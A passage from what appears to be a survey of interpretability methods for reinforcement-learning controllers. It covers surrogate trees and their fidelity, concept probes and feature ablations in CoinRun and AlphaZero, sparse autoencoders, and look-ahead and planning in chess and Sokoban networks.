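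The program starts with one region and trains its linear policy on 100 recorded episodes. It then uses the original controller's critic to estimate the value of the copy's action in each state far from the centre. It groups the states with the lowest values into clusters, makes the centre of each cluster the centre of a new region, and trains all the linear policies again. Deproost and colleagues compared this with placing new centres at random. They used controllers trained with TD3 and ran each method 20 times.

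| Task | Original's return | Return, critic / random | Regions, critic / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 / 13.4 | 3.6 / 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 / 91.9 | 5.8 / 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 / 160.8 | 55.9 / 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 / 195.1 | 116.7 / 363.8 |

The version that used the critic needed far fewer regions than the one with random centres. Its returns were slightly lower in Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, but on the walker it achieved a higher return with a third of the regions, which is the clearest evidence for using the critic.

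One Mountain Car copy had only three regions, and its formulas are easy to read. In the middle region, the force on the car is

−1.846 × position + 39.945 × velocity − 1.567

At position −0.573, the copy pushes a stationary car to the left with a force of 0.51, but pushes a car moving right at 0.02 to the right with a force of 0.29. In the region furthest to the right, it always applies the full force of 1 to the right. The copy therefore backs the car up the left slope, then accelerates it to the right once it is rolling that way.

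The walker's copy is much harder to read. With 24 inputs and four motors, its 117 linear policies have about 11,700 coefficients.

Another weakness is that the method places new centres where values are low, and a value can be low because the situation is bad, even if the copy's action is the best available. Suppose the copy wrongly goes left at the junction, an action worth 5, while at a dead end elsewhere both actions are worth 1. The method would add a region at the dead end first, although the copy's choice there makes no difference. VIPER's weight would be 4 at the junction and 0 at the dead end.

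*ORCAID* (2026) copies controllers with continuous actions into rules, then uses the rules to look for weaknesses in the original controller. It mirrors a rule, for example from left to right, and makes the controller follow the mirrored rule in the matching situations. If the return rises, the original controller was acting badly in those situations.

### Equal reward

A copy can earn the same reward as the original while following a different rule. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, give an example from CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart. For controllers trained with each of three algorithms, they calculated Shapley values for the features of each state, grouped states with similar values, and fitted a line to the states on the boundary between the groups. Each resulting copy multiplies the four features by the coefficients below,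 adds the constant, and pushes the cart left if the total is positive and right otherwise.

| Original | Cart position | Cart velocity | Pole angle | Pole's angular velocity | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | −0.5 | −0.687 | −1.09 | −1 | −0.018 |
| PPO | −0.193 | −0.523 | −1 | −1 | +0.0014 |
| A2C | −0.4875 | −0.9811 | −1.09 | −1 | 0 |

All three copies achieved the maximum score of 500, but they do not always choose the same action. When the cart is stationary at position 1 and the pole is upright but turning left at 0.3 radians per second, the deep Q-network's copy gets a total of −0.22 and pushes right, while PPO's copy gets +0.11 and pushes left. PPO's copy would still have passed the reward test if someone had presented it as an explanation of the deep Q-network.

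Some copies even get more reward than the original networks, as the copies of the PPO and A2C controllers did in Mountain Car. This is useful to someone who wants a good controller, but it also shows that the copies behave differently from the controllers they are meant to explain.

### Equal actions

Fidelity is a more direct test, and researchers usually measure it as the share of states in which the two policies choose the same action:

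F = (number of states where the actions match) / (number of states tested)

High fidelity does not guarantee a similar return, because a few mistakes can lower the return more than many others do. Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme case, a corridor where the original walks left and then steps down just before the end to collect the full reward. A copy that always goes left makes only one mistake but gets no reward, while one that always goes right differs from the original at almost every step but gets nearly the full reward at the other end.

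How often a copy matches a controller's actions can be a poor guide to how well it plays. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) extended the Shapley method to Atari games. One copy matched a PPO controller's actions 82.9% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man but played poorly. Another matched a deep Q-network's actions only 54.7% of the time in Road Runner but scored higher than the network.

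In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained copies on all the states from 1,000 episodes, whereas the earlier method used only boundary states. For a deep Q-network playing Lunar Lander, a decision tree chose the same action in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the original's return. A logistic regression, which computes action probabilities from weighted sums of the features, agreed in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the original's return. In both Atari games, the A2C controller always took the same action, so every copy matched it perfectly and the comparison was uninformative.

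Fidelity also depends on which states the researchers test. In the CoinRun training levels, a tree that goes to the coin, one that goes to the wall and one that moves right could all match the controller closely, but they would behave differently in the altered levels.

### Equal reasoning

Two policies can choose the same action in every tested state for different reasons. In the road-sign example of Beechey and colleagues, a decision tree that checks the arrow and one that checks the distance would choose the same action on both signs. To find out which tree matches the controller, one would have to test the controller on a sign that never occurs in the task.

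A copy that agrees with the original on every possible input may still reach its decisions in a different way. A table listing AlphaZero's move in every position would have perfect fidelity, but it would look moves up instead of searching for them. VIPER's decision tree for Pong receives the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers, whereas the original network works from the screen image, so the tree cannot explain how the network finds the ball.

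Qian and colleagues' Atari copies also leave out the processing of the screen. A neural network first reduces the screen to 16 numbers, called features, and a decision tree tests those. One path through a Ms. Pac-Man tree leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A person can follow each test, but nobody has established what the features mean.

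A surrogate can still summarise behaviour and suggest experiments. If a tree's action changes when the ball crosses a certain height, researchers can move the ball across that height and see whether the network's action changes too. If it does, that would support the tree as a description of when the network acts, but not of how it computes the action. A copy of the actor also does not explain the critic. Vouros (2023) notes in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these systems contain several interdependent models, so one interpretable model may not be enough.

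### Using the copy as the controller

One reply is to run the surrogate instead of the network. The tree's rules are then the controller's actual rules, so whether they match the network's no longer matters for understanding the deployed system. The tree still has to perform well, and flaws like the one in simplified Pong still matter, but people can look for them in the controller that will run.

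The simpler model often gets a lower return than the original network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares networks with trees limited to a size of 1,024. The average return fell from 8,898 for the network to 5,023 for the tree on HalfCheetah, and from 3,917 to 1,815 on Walker2d. It did not fall on Swimmer, a simpler simulated robot than those two, and one Lunar Lander tree scored 233 where its network had scored 149.

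A larger tree can preserve more of the return but is harder to read. VIPER's HalfCheetah tree kept 96% of its network's score with 9,757 nodes. If that tree were balanced, reaching an action would take about 13 tests, but understanding the whole policy would mean reading nearly 4,900 leaves. Kohler and colleagues therefore measure the time to compute one action separately from the size of the whole policy. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a computer can always list the tests behind a deep VIPER tree's action, but a person could not work through the tree unaided.

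Developers can also avoid copying by training a readable policy from the start. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses policy gradients to train decision trees directly on the reward, so nothing is lost in converting a network into a tree. The tree still needs inputs with clear meanings, such as a robot's joint angles rather than the pixels of a video game.

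## Finding concepts inside policy and value networks

A surrogate policy can match a controller's actions without using the same information, so researchers also search the original network's activations for concepts that people recognise. They have found representations of video game objects, stages of a plan and ideas from chess theory. But a network can store information that does not affect its actions. If it has one head for choosing actions and another for estimating future reward, the information may affect only the estimate.

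### Clusters in a deep Q-network

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied deep Q-networks trained on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and used t-SNE to plot the states on a flat map, with similar activations close together. They then coloured the map by features such as the ball's position or the network's value estimate.

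In Breakout, one group of clusters contained states where the controller was digging a tunnel through the left side of the bricks. Once play entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished. Another cluster came from an emulator bug that sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high values as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network grouped states by how the game would develop as well as by how the screen looked.

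The map also helped the researchers find faults. The program replaced missing frames at the start of a game with blank ones, and the network put these opening states in separate clusters and gave them wrong values.

In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. It earns the reward for divers only if it surfaces with six of them, and it loses a life if it surfaces with none. The controller's activations separated states with a collected diver from states without one, but having a diver did not raise its value estimates. The controller never collected more than two divers and sometimes shot at divers. It scored about 5,000, compared with about 100,000 for human experts.

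Yet the network did use information about the divers. The controller had learned not to surface without one, and after collecting one it followed a distinct route through the map to refill its air supply. Information about a diver can change which action has the highest Q-value without raising that value.

Clusters can also reflect information that does not affect any output. The output layer computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of the 512 activations. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, and so at most 18 Q-values. The activations can therefore vary in at least 494 independent directions without changing any Q-value. Before making the map, Zahavy and colleagues reduced the activations to the 50 directions with the most variation. Those directions are not necessarily the ones that affect the Q-values.

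### Stored information and used information

The same problem arises with probes. Suppose the last shared layer of an actor-critic network has three units, each of which is 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. The first indicates that the larger reward is on the right, the second that a lamp promising a bonus of 3 in either direction is lit, and the third that the sky is cloudy. The heads compute

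score for right minus score for left = 4h₁ − 2

V = 8 + 3h₂

With all three units at 1, the controller goes right 88% of the time and the value is 11. The table shows what a probe finds for each concept and what happens if an experimenter sets that concept's unit to 0.

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Chance of going right after the change | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward on the right | 100% | 12% | 11 |
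| Lamp lit | 100% | 88% | 8 |
| Cloudy sky | 100% | 88% | 11 |

The probe is perfect in every row, although the policy head uses only the first concept, the value head uses only the second, and neither uses the third. Only the changes to the units show which concepts each head uses.

### Readable features in a CoinRun network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues interpreted the features of a network trained to play CoinRun, and removed some of them. This is the game in which a later controller ran past the place its critic valued most. They trained the network with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Its input was a single 64-by-64-pixel colour image, with the character's velocity drawn in a corner. The policy and value heads shared every hidden layer, and the last layer output nine action scores and one value. Since the only reward was for reaching the coin, the value estimated the chance of finishing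 the level, slightly discounted for time.

The most readable layer was the third of five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. At each position in the image this layer has 32 numbers, called channels. To find out how they contributed to the value, Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients:

attribution of activation aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂V/∂aᵢ at αa) dα

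The method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up each one's effect on the value along the way. The attributions sum to the difference between the actual value and the value with the whole layer at zero. Suppose a coin channel raises the value by 0.1 per unit until its activation reaches 1, then has no further effect, and its activation is now 2. The ordinary gradient is 0, which would suggest that the coin does not matter. The integrated gradient is 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, the amount the coin added, because the gradient is 0.1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest.

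The next step was to group the channels with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates one large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ W × H

Each row of A holds the attributions for one position in one image, with one column per channel. Each row of H defines a feature as a weighted combination of channels, and W gives the strength of each feature at each position. NMF cannot handle negative numbers, so Hilton and colleagues put the positive and negative attributions in separate rows. They named each feature by looking at the image patches where it was strongest.

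This produced features for buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left, and one that covered both the character and enemies moving right. Most of the features nearly matched single channels. A feature's name could still be incomplete, because a channel can respond to unrelated things in different parts of the image. For example, the coin feature also responded to the velocity display when the character was moving right at full speed.

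### Explaining failures and removing features

The trained controller failed fewer than 1% of levels. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the character was in the air. The network had no memory of earlier frames, so the controller steered too far right, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late. In another, the controller pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made the character step off a box and onto an enemy.

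Hilton and colleagues also searched for steps with unusually high or low advantage estimates. At one step, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the character, which was grey-blue and crouching, was detected as a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the controller's actions.

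Attributions can mislead when two objects always appear together. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a coin and a long wall, which both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both options give the same total, so ordinary levels cannot show which is better. A positive attribution for the coin therefore does not show how the value would change if the coin appeared somewhere else.

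To test whether the features mattered, they edited the network's weights to remove one feature at a time. If v is the feature's direction in the space of channels, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They built this matrix into the weights of the next layer and ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure.

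| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly increased collisions with the object it targeted. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise in collisions with enemies moving right. Although the researchers had found the features through the value head, removing them changed the controller's actions, so the policy head must also depend on them. This is much stronger evidence that the controller uses the features than a successful probe would be.

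Removing the buzzsaw feature, however, caused only about 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Further editing could not raise this figure above about 50% without harming other abilities, so the network had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

### Does varied training make features readable?

Hilton and colleagues found readable features only in networks trained on many different levels. Their diversity hypothesis is that readable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the readable features were mostly objects. A network trained on only a few arrangements can do well by memorising them, without a general buzzsaw detector.

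They chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers separately judged how many of the networks' features made sense. The table shows the average results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
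| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

A network trained on 100 levels had features that focused on irrelevant background objects. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. Raileanu and Fergus described the same kind of memorising in the game Ninja.

The judgements were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The raters did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess from how smoothly the value rose. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The number of levels also affected how well the networks played new levels, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of general skill.

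Another result did not fit the simplest version of the hypothesis. Hilton and colleagues tried to generate images that strongly activated particular units, a method that works well for image classifiers, but got only clouds of colour. Retraining the network on more varied images, which included randomly generated artwork, did not help. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

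AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its network did not come from human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such concepts in the network alone, without AlphaZero's move search. The policy and value heads share 20 blocks of layers, each with 16,384 activations, and both take the last block's output as input.

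McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 of these and took others from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, which scores aspects of a position like material (the pieces each side has), mobility and king safety. For each concept they trained a linear probe on 100,000 positions from human games, choosing its weights w and constant b to minimise

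average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

Here z is the list of activations and c is the correct value of the concept. The second term makes most of the weights zero, so that the probe has to rely on a small number of activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe output a probability instead. McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every block and for many checkpoints, and scored the probes on 30,000 other positions with

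r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A network cannot add information that its input lacks, but it can rearrange the information so that a simple formula can extract it. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared each score with those of probes trained on the raw input and on a network with random weights.

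For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly with depth through the first ten blocks and then levelled off. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the longer 2021 preprint by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, reports that probes for Stockfish's overall score reached an r² above 0.75. Other probes failed, especially those for concepts involving pawns. The network may still represent a concept when its probe fails, but in a form that a sparse linear formula cannot capture.

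The network's play changed at around the same time. The version from 32,000 steps beat the version from 16,000 steps in all 100 of their games. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, studied these games before seeing the probe results and concluded that the earlier version valued pieces only crudely. The network's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. This timing fits the idea that the policy relies on the concepts, but training could also have improved the policy and the network's representation of the concepts independently.

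### From a decoded concept to the value head

McGrath and colleagues then examined how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's value estimates. They fitted the formula

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

where c is now a list of concept values for a position, w gives each one a weight, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If a pawn had a weight of 0.2 and a queen nine times as much, being a pawn ahead would give a value of about 0.20 and being a queen ahead about 0.95, assuming that b is 0.

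When the list contained only differences in piece counts, the weights settled after about 128,000 steps near the values chess players conventionally use. When it included broader concepts, material became important first, and king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

One of these concepts, "imbalance", is Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces. Probes could read it from early blocks but not from the last shared block, and its weight in the value formula was close to zero. McGrath and colleagues considered this consistent with imbalance playing no direct role in the value estimate. The early blocks might still use it to compute something else that the heads need. Someone who probed only those blocks could easily have concluded that AlphaZero uses imbalance to judge a position.

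Scores for threats and material also fell in later blocks of the trained network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a different chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50% to 65% in deeper layers. The later layers either discard these concepts or store them in a more complicated form.

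A weakness of the value formula is that it takes its inputs from the board rather than from the network's activations, so it is in effect a surrogate for the value head. A large weight for king safety shows that the value tends to rise with king safety, but the head could depend on something that merely correlates with it. The formula also leaves out the policy head.

Changing one concept at a time to test its effect is difficult in chess because concepts depend on each other. As McGrath and colleagues point out, if a queen is shielding its own king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Experimenters could change the network's activations instead of the board, but this may produce combinations of activations that never occur in play, and the later layers may then produce meaningless outputs.

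Behavioural tests avoid this problem. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) probed AlphaZero-style controllers for concepts from the board game Hex and tested whether their play reflected the same concepts. A controller that passes both kinds of test probably has some working version of the concept, although its moves could still depend on a part of the network that the probe did not cover.

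### New concepts for grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. To look for others, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started with AlphaZero's search. From a given position they took the line of play that the search preferred and a worse line that it had also considered. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

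v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations along the better and the worse line. Such a vector represents something that the better line has more of. Reversing the inequality finds things that the better line avoids.

The researchers searched for concept vectors in the last layer of the shared trunk and a layer of the policy head, where activations for positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than those for positions from human games (8,269 compared with 7,857 in the trunk layer). A vector from the trunk could affect either the policy head or the value head, but one from the policy head cannot affect the value head.

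The next two tests removed all but about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. For the first, Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions typical of the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second test kept a vector only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games, and it removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

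Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
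|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the same square. Three moves after the retreat, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that works only because of that pawn move. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two afterwards.

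Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with that mix of gains and losses, a standard error calculated across the concepts would be at least 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant, but less clearly.

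It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned, because the experiment with them, unlike the one with early versions of AlphaZero, had no comparison group that studied random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Some puzzles may also have been harder than others.

Successful teaching also doesn't show that AlphaZero itself uses the vector to choose moves. The vector picks out positions whose solutions have something in common, and both the grandmasters and the early versions of AlphaZero learned from those solutions rather than from the vector. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer preprint, tests whether the policy uses concept vectors by amplifying them inside the network. This addresses the question directly, although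 the amplified activations may be unlike any in normal play.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can find many features at once without a list of concepts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that this may be necessary because a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has units. Each unit therefore mixes parts of several quantities, and each quantity is spread over several units. The autoencoder is a small extra network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. If training works well, each number in the list stands for one quantity.

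Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features affect the controller's actions. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to address this in a controller for the Game of Hidden Rules, in which a player has to work out an unstated rule for clearing pieces from a board. The autoencoder's training loss includes a term for the controller's actions:

L = ‖ĥ − h‖² + β × (sum of the features) + 0.1 × ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

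The first term compares the reconstructed activations ĥ with the real ones, h. The second keeps most features z at zero. In the third, an added linear layer G predicts the policy's action scores, ℓ, from the features.

For example, suppose the background colour changes a policy's activations by 10 but doesn't affect its actions, while the location of a reward changes the activations by only 0.5 but shifts one action score by 3. Leaving out the background would add 10² = 100 to the reconstruction error, and leaving out the reward's location would add only 0.25. Including the reward's location would therefore do little to reduce an ordinary autoencoder's loss, even though it is the feature that affects the policy's actions. The third term adds 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 to the loss when that feature is left out.

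The background feature would remain, because the third term does not penalise features that have no effect on actions. The added layer G is also separate from the controller, so it can predict an action from a feature that is only correlated with that action. To test whether the controller uses a feature, an experimenter would have to remove the feature from the activations and run the original network, as Hilton and colleagues did with buzzsaws. In an actor-critic network, recording the action probabilities and the value separately would also show which head depends on the feature.

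Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) builds on Schut and colleagues' comparison of better and worse lines of play, and trains the autoencoder to favour features that differ between the two. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) notes that attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different squares, can also mix several features together, and that attention has its own sparse method.

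Features from a policy may be harder to interpret than those from a language model. A language model's outputs are words, so researchers can check their interpretation of a feature by seeing which words it makes more likely. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of robot controllers, notes that methods for inspecting language models rely on this readable vocabulary. It also warns that a policy's representations might not form clean concepts, in which case even a well-trained autoencoder would produce features with no simple name.

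## Tracing how a network plans its actions

Causal interventions can help show how information in a network leads to an action. Researchers have used them to study where a controller is heading, whether a chess network computes later moves, and how a puzzle-solving network builds a plan.

### Redirecting a mouse in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a controller that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The controller came from experiments by Langosco and colleagues. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

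Mini and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze containing cheese. They found 11 channels inside the network that were most active at the position matching the cheese's location. When they raised a single activation at another position, the mouse tended to head there, even though the maze had not changed.

Editing a single channel gave only partial control of the mouse because the network stored the cheese's location in several channels at once. The edits are good evidence that the policy uses these channels to decide where to go, but they do not explain how it finds a route through the walls.

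### Later moves in a chess network

A chess player often chooses a move because of what it makes possible later. AlphaZero looks ahead in this way with a search program outside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether a policy network can also look ahead internally. The paper studies the network from Leela Chess Zero with the search switched off. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Even without search, it reaches a rating of over 2,600 on Lichess.

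In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information stored on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, a causal intervention that works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability p of the correct first move.
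2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and record the network's activations for the changed position.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), have fallen.

The researchers chose changes to chess positions that strongly affected Leela's move but barely affected a weaker network's, because a simple rule of thumb would probably miss the importance of such changes. They also kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network did not, about 22,500 out of 900,000.

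In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Leela's attention heads copy information between squares, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. One head in layer 12 often moved information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing the single weight between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. A simple probe could also read the best move two turns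 ahead with 92% accuracy.

The three results support each other, but they come from positions that the researchers selected because look-ahead was likely. In 83% of these positions, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining positions. The squares of the opponent's reply also mattered less than those of the third move, and Jenner and colleagues were unsure why. The experiments show that the network represents a promising line of play, but not that it compares several lines as a search program would.

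Leela's network normally receives earlier positions as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues adapted it to use only the current position, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the same version because it makes it easier to create altered positions.

### Correct moves that later layers overrule

A network that looks ahead may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's policy would choose after each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result to the policy head. Using Jenner and colleagues' selection rules, they found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the correct move but the full network played a different one, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

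Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on these "forgotten puzzles" and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. The network still represented the later moves, and these representations still raised the probability of the correct first move. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the final output replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. In 63%, the correct move was still the first choice just before the last feed-forward layer, the final step of computation in the shared layers.

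The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is causal evidence for the explanation, but most of the solutions were sacrifices, so a general push towards aggressive play would probably recover many of them too. The late layers also improve play overall. In a tournament between the policies from different layers, the last three layers raised the rating from 1,117 to 2,268.

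In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the policy chose. But the network has to evaluate each of those positions separately, so the policy head does not have these estimates when it chooses a move from the original position. In the complete chess program, the search makes this comparison. Sandmann and colleagues found that the search's results, which are the policy's training target, would put almost all the weight on the correct move.

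### What planning means without a world model

A world model predicts how an action will change the environment. AlphaZero, for example, plans with the rules of chess as its model. A model-free controller has no separate world model, so if it plans, it must do so inside layers trained only to choose actions and predict reward.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning. The controller must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the results. It does not need a complete model of its environment.

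*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. The network represents it causally if a simple probe can read it and changing the activations changes the actions accordingly. Search also requires the network to produce several complete or partial plans, evaluate their outcomes and choose the one with the highest value.

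Both groups studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The character cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. In Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues' version, the network receives a reward of -0.1 for each step, 1 for putting a box on a target, -1 for taking one off, and 10 for finishing the level.

The controller is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers with memory, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each action, the network runs through the three layers three times, in passes called ticks. The final activations pass through a layer of 256 units to a policy head and a value head. The version that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained has about 1.29 million weights.

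Guez and colleagues had already found behaviour that suggested planning. The network solved more levels if it received the first image several times before it had to act. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%. Extra computation could also help a network that doesn't plan, so both groups looked for a plan in the activations.

### Reading a plan from the board

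Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts on each square: the direction from which the character will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the character will next push a box off it. The value of each concept is up, down, left, right or never. If the character will push a box two squares to the right and then one square down, the squares the box leaves have the values "right", "right" and "down", which together describe the box's route.

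A probe for one square used only the 32 activations that a layer stored there, so it had just 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Most squares have the value "never", and a probe that always gave that answer would often be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each of the five values, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. The macro score is the average over all five values. *Model-Free Planning*, a plain-language account of the study, reports scores above 0.8 for the character's movements and 0.86 for the boxes'. Similar probes that received the board instead of the activations scored only 0.2 and 0.25.

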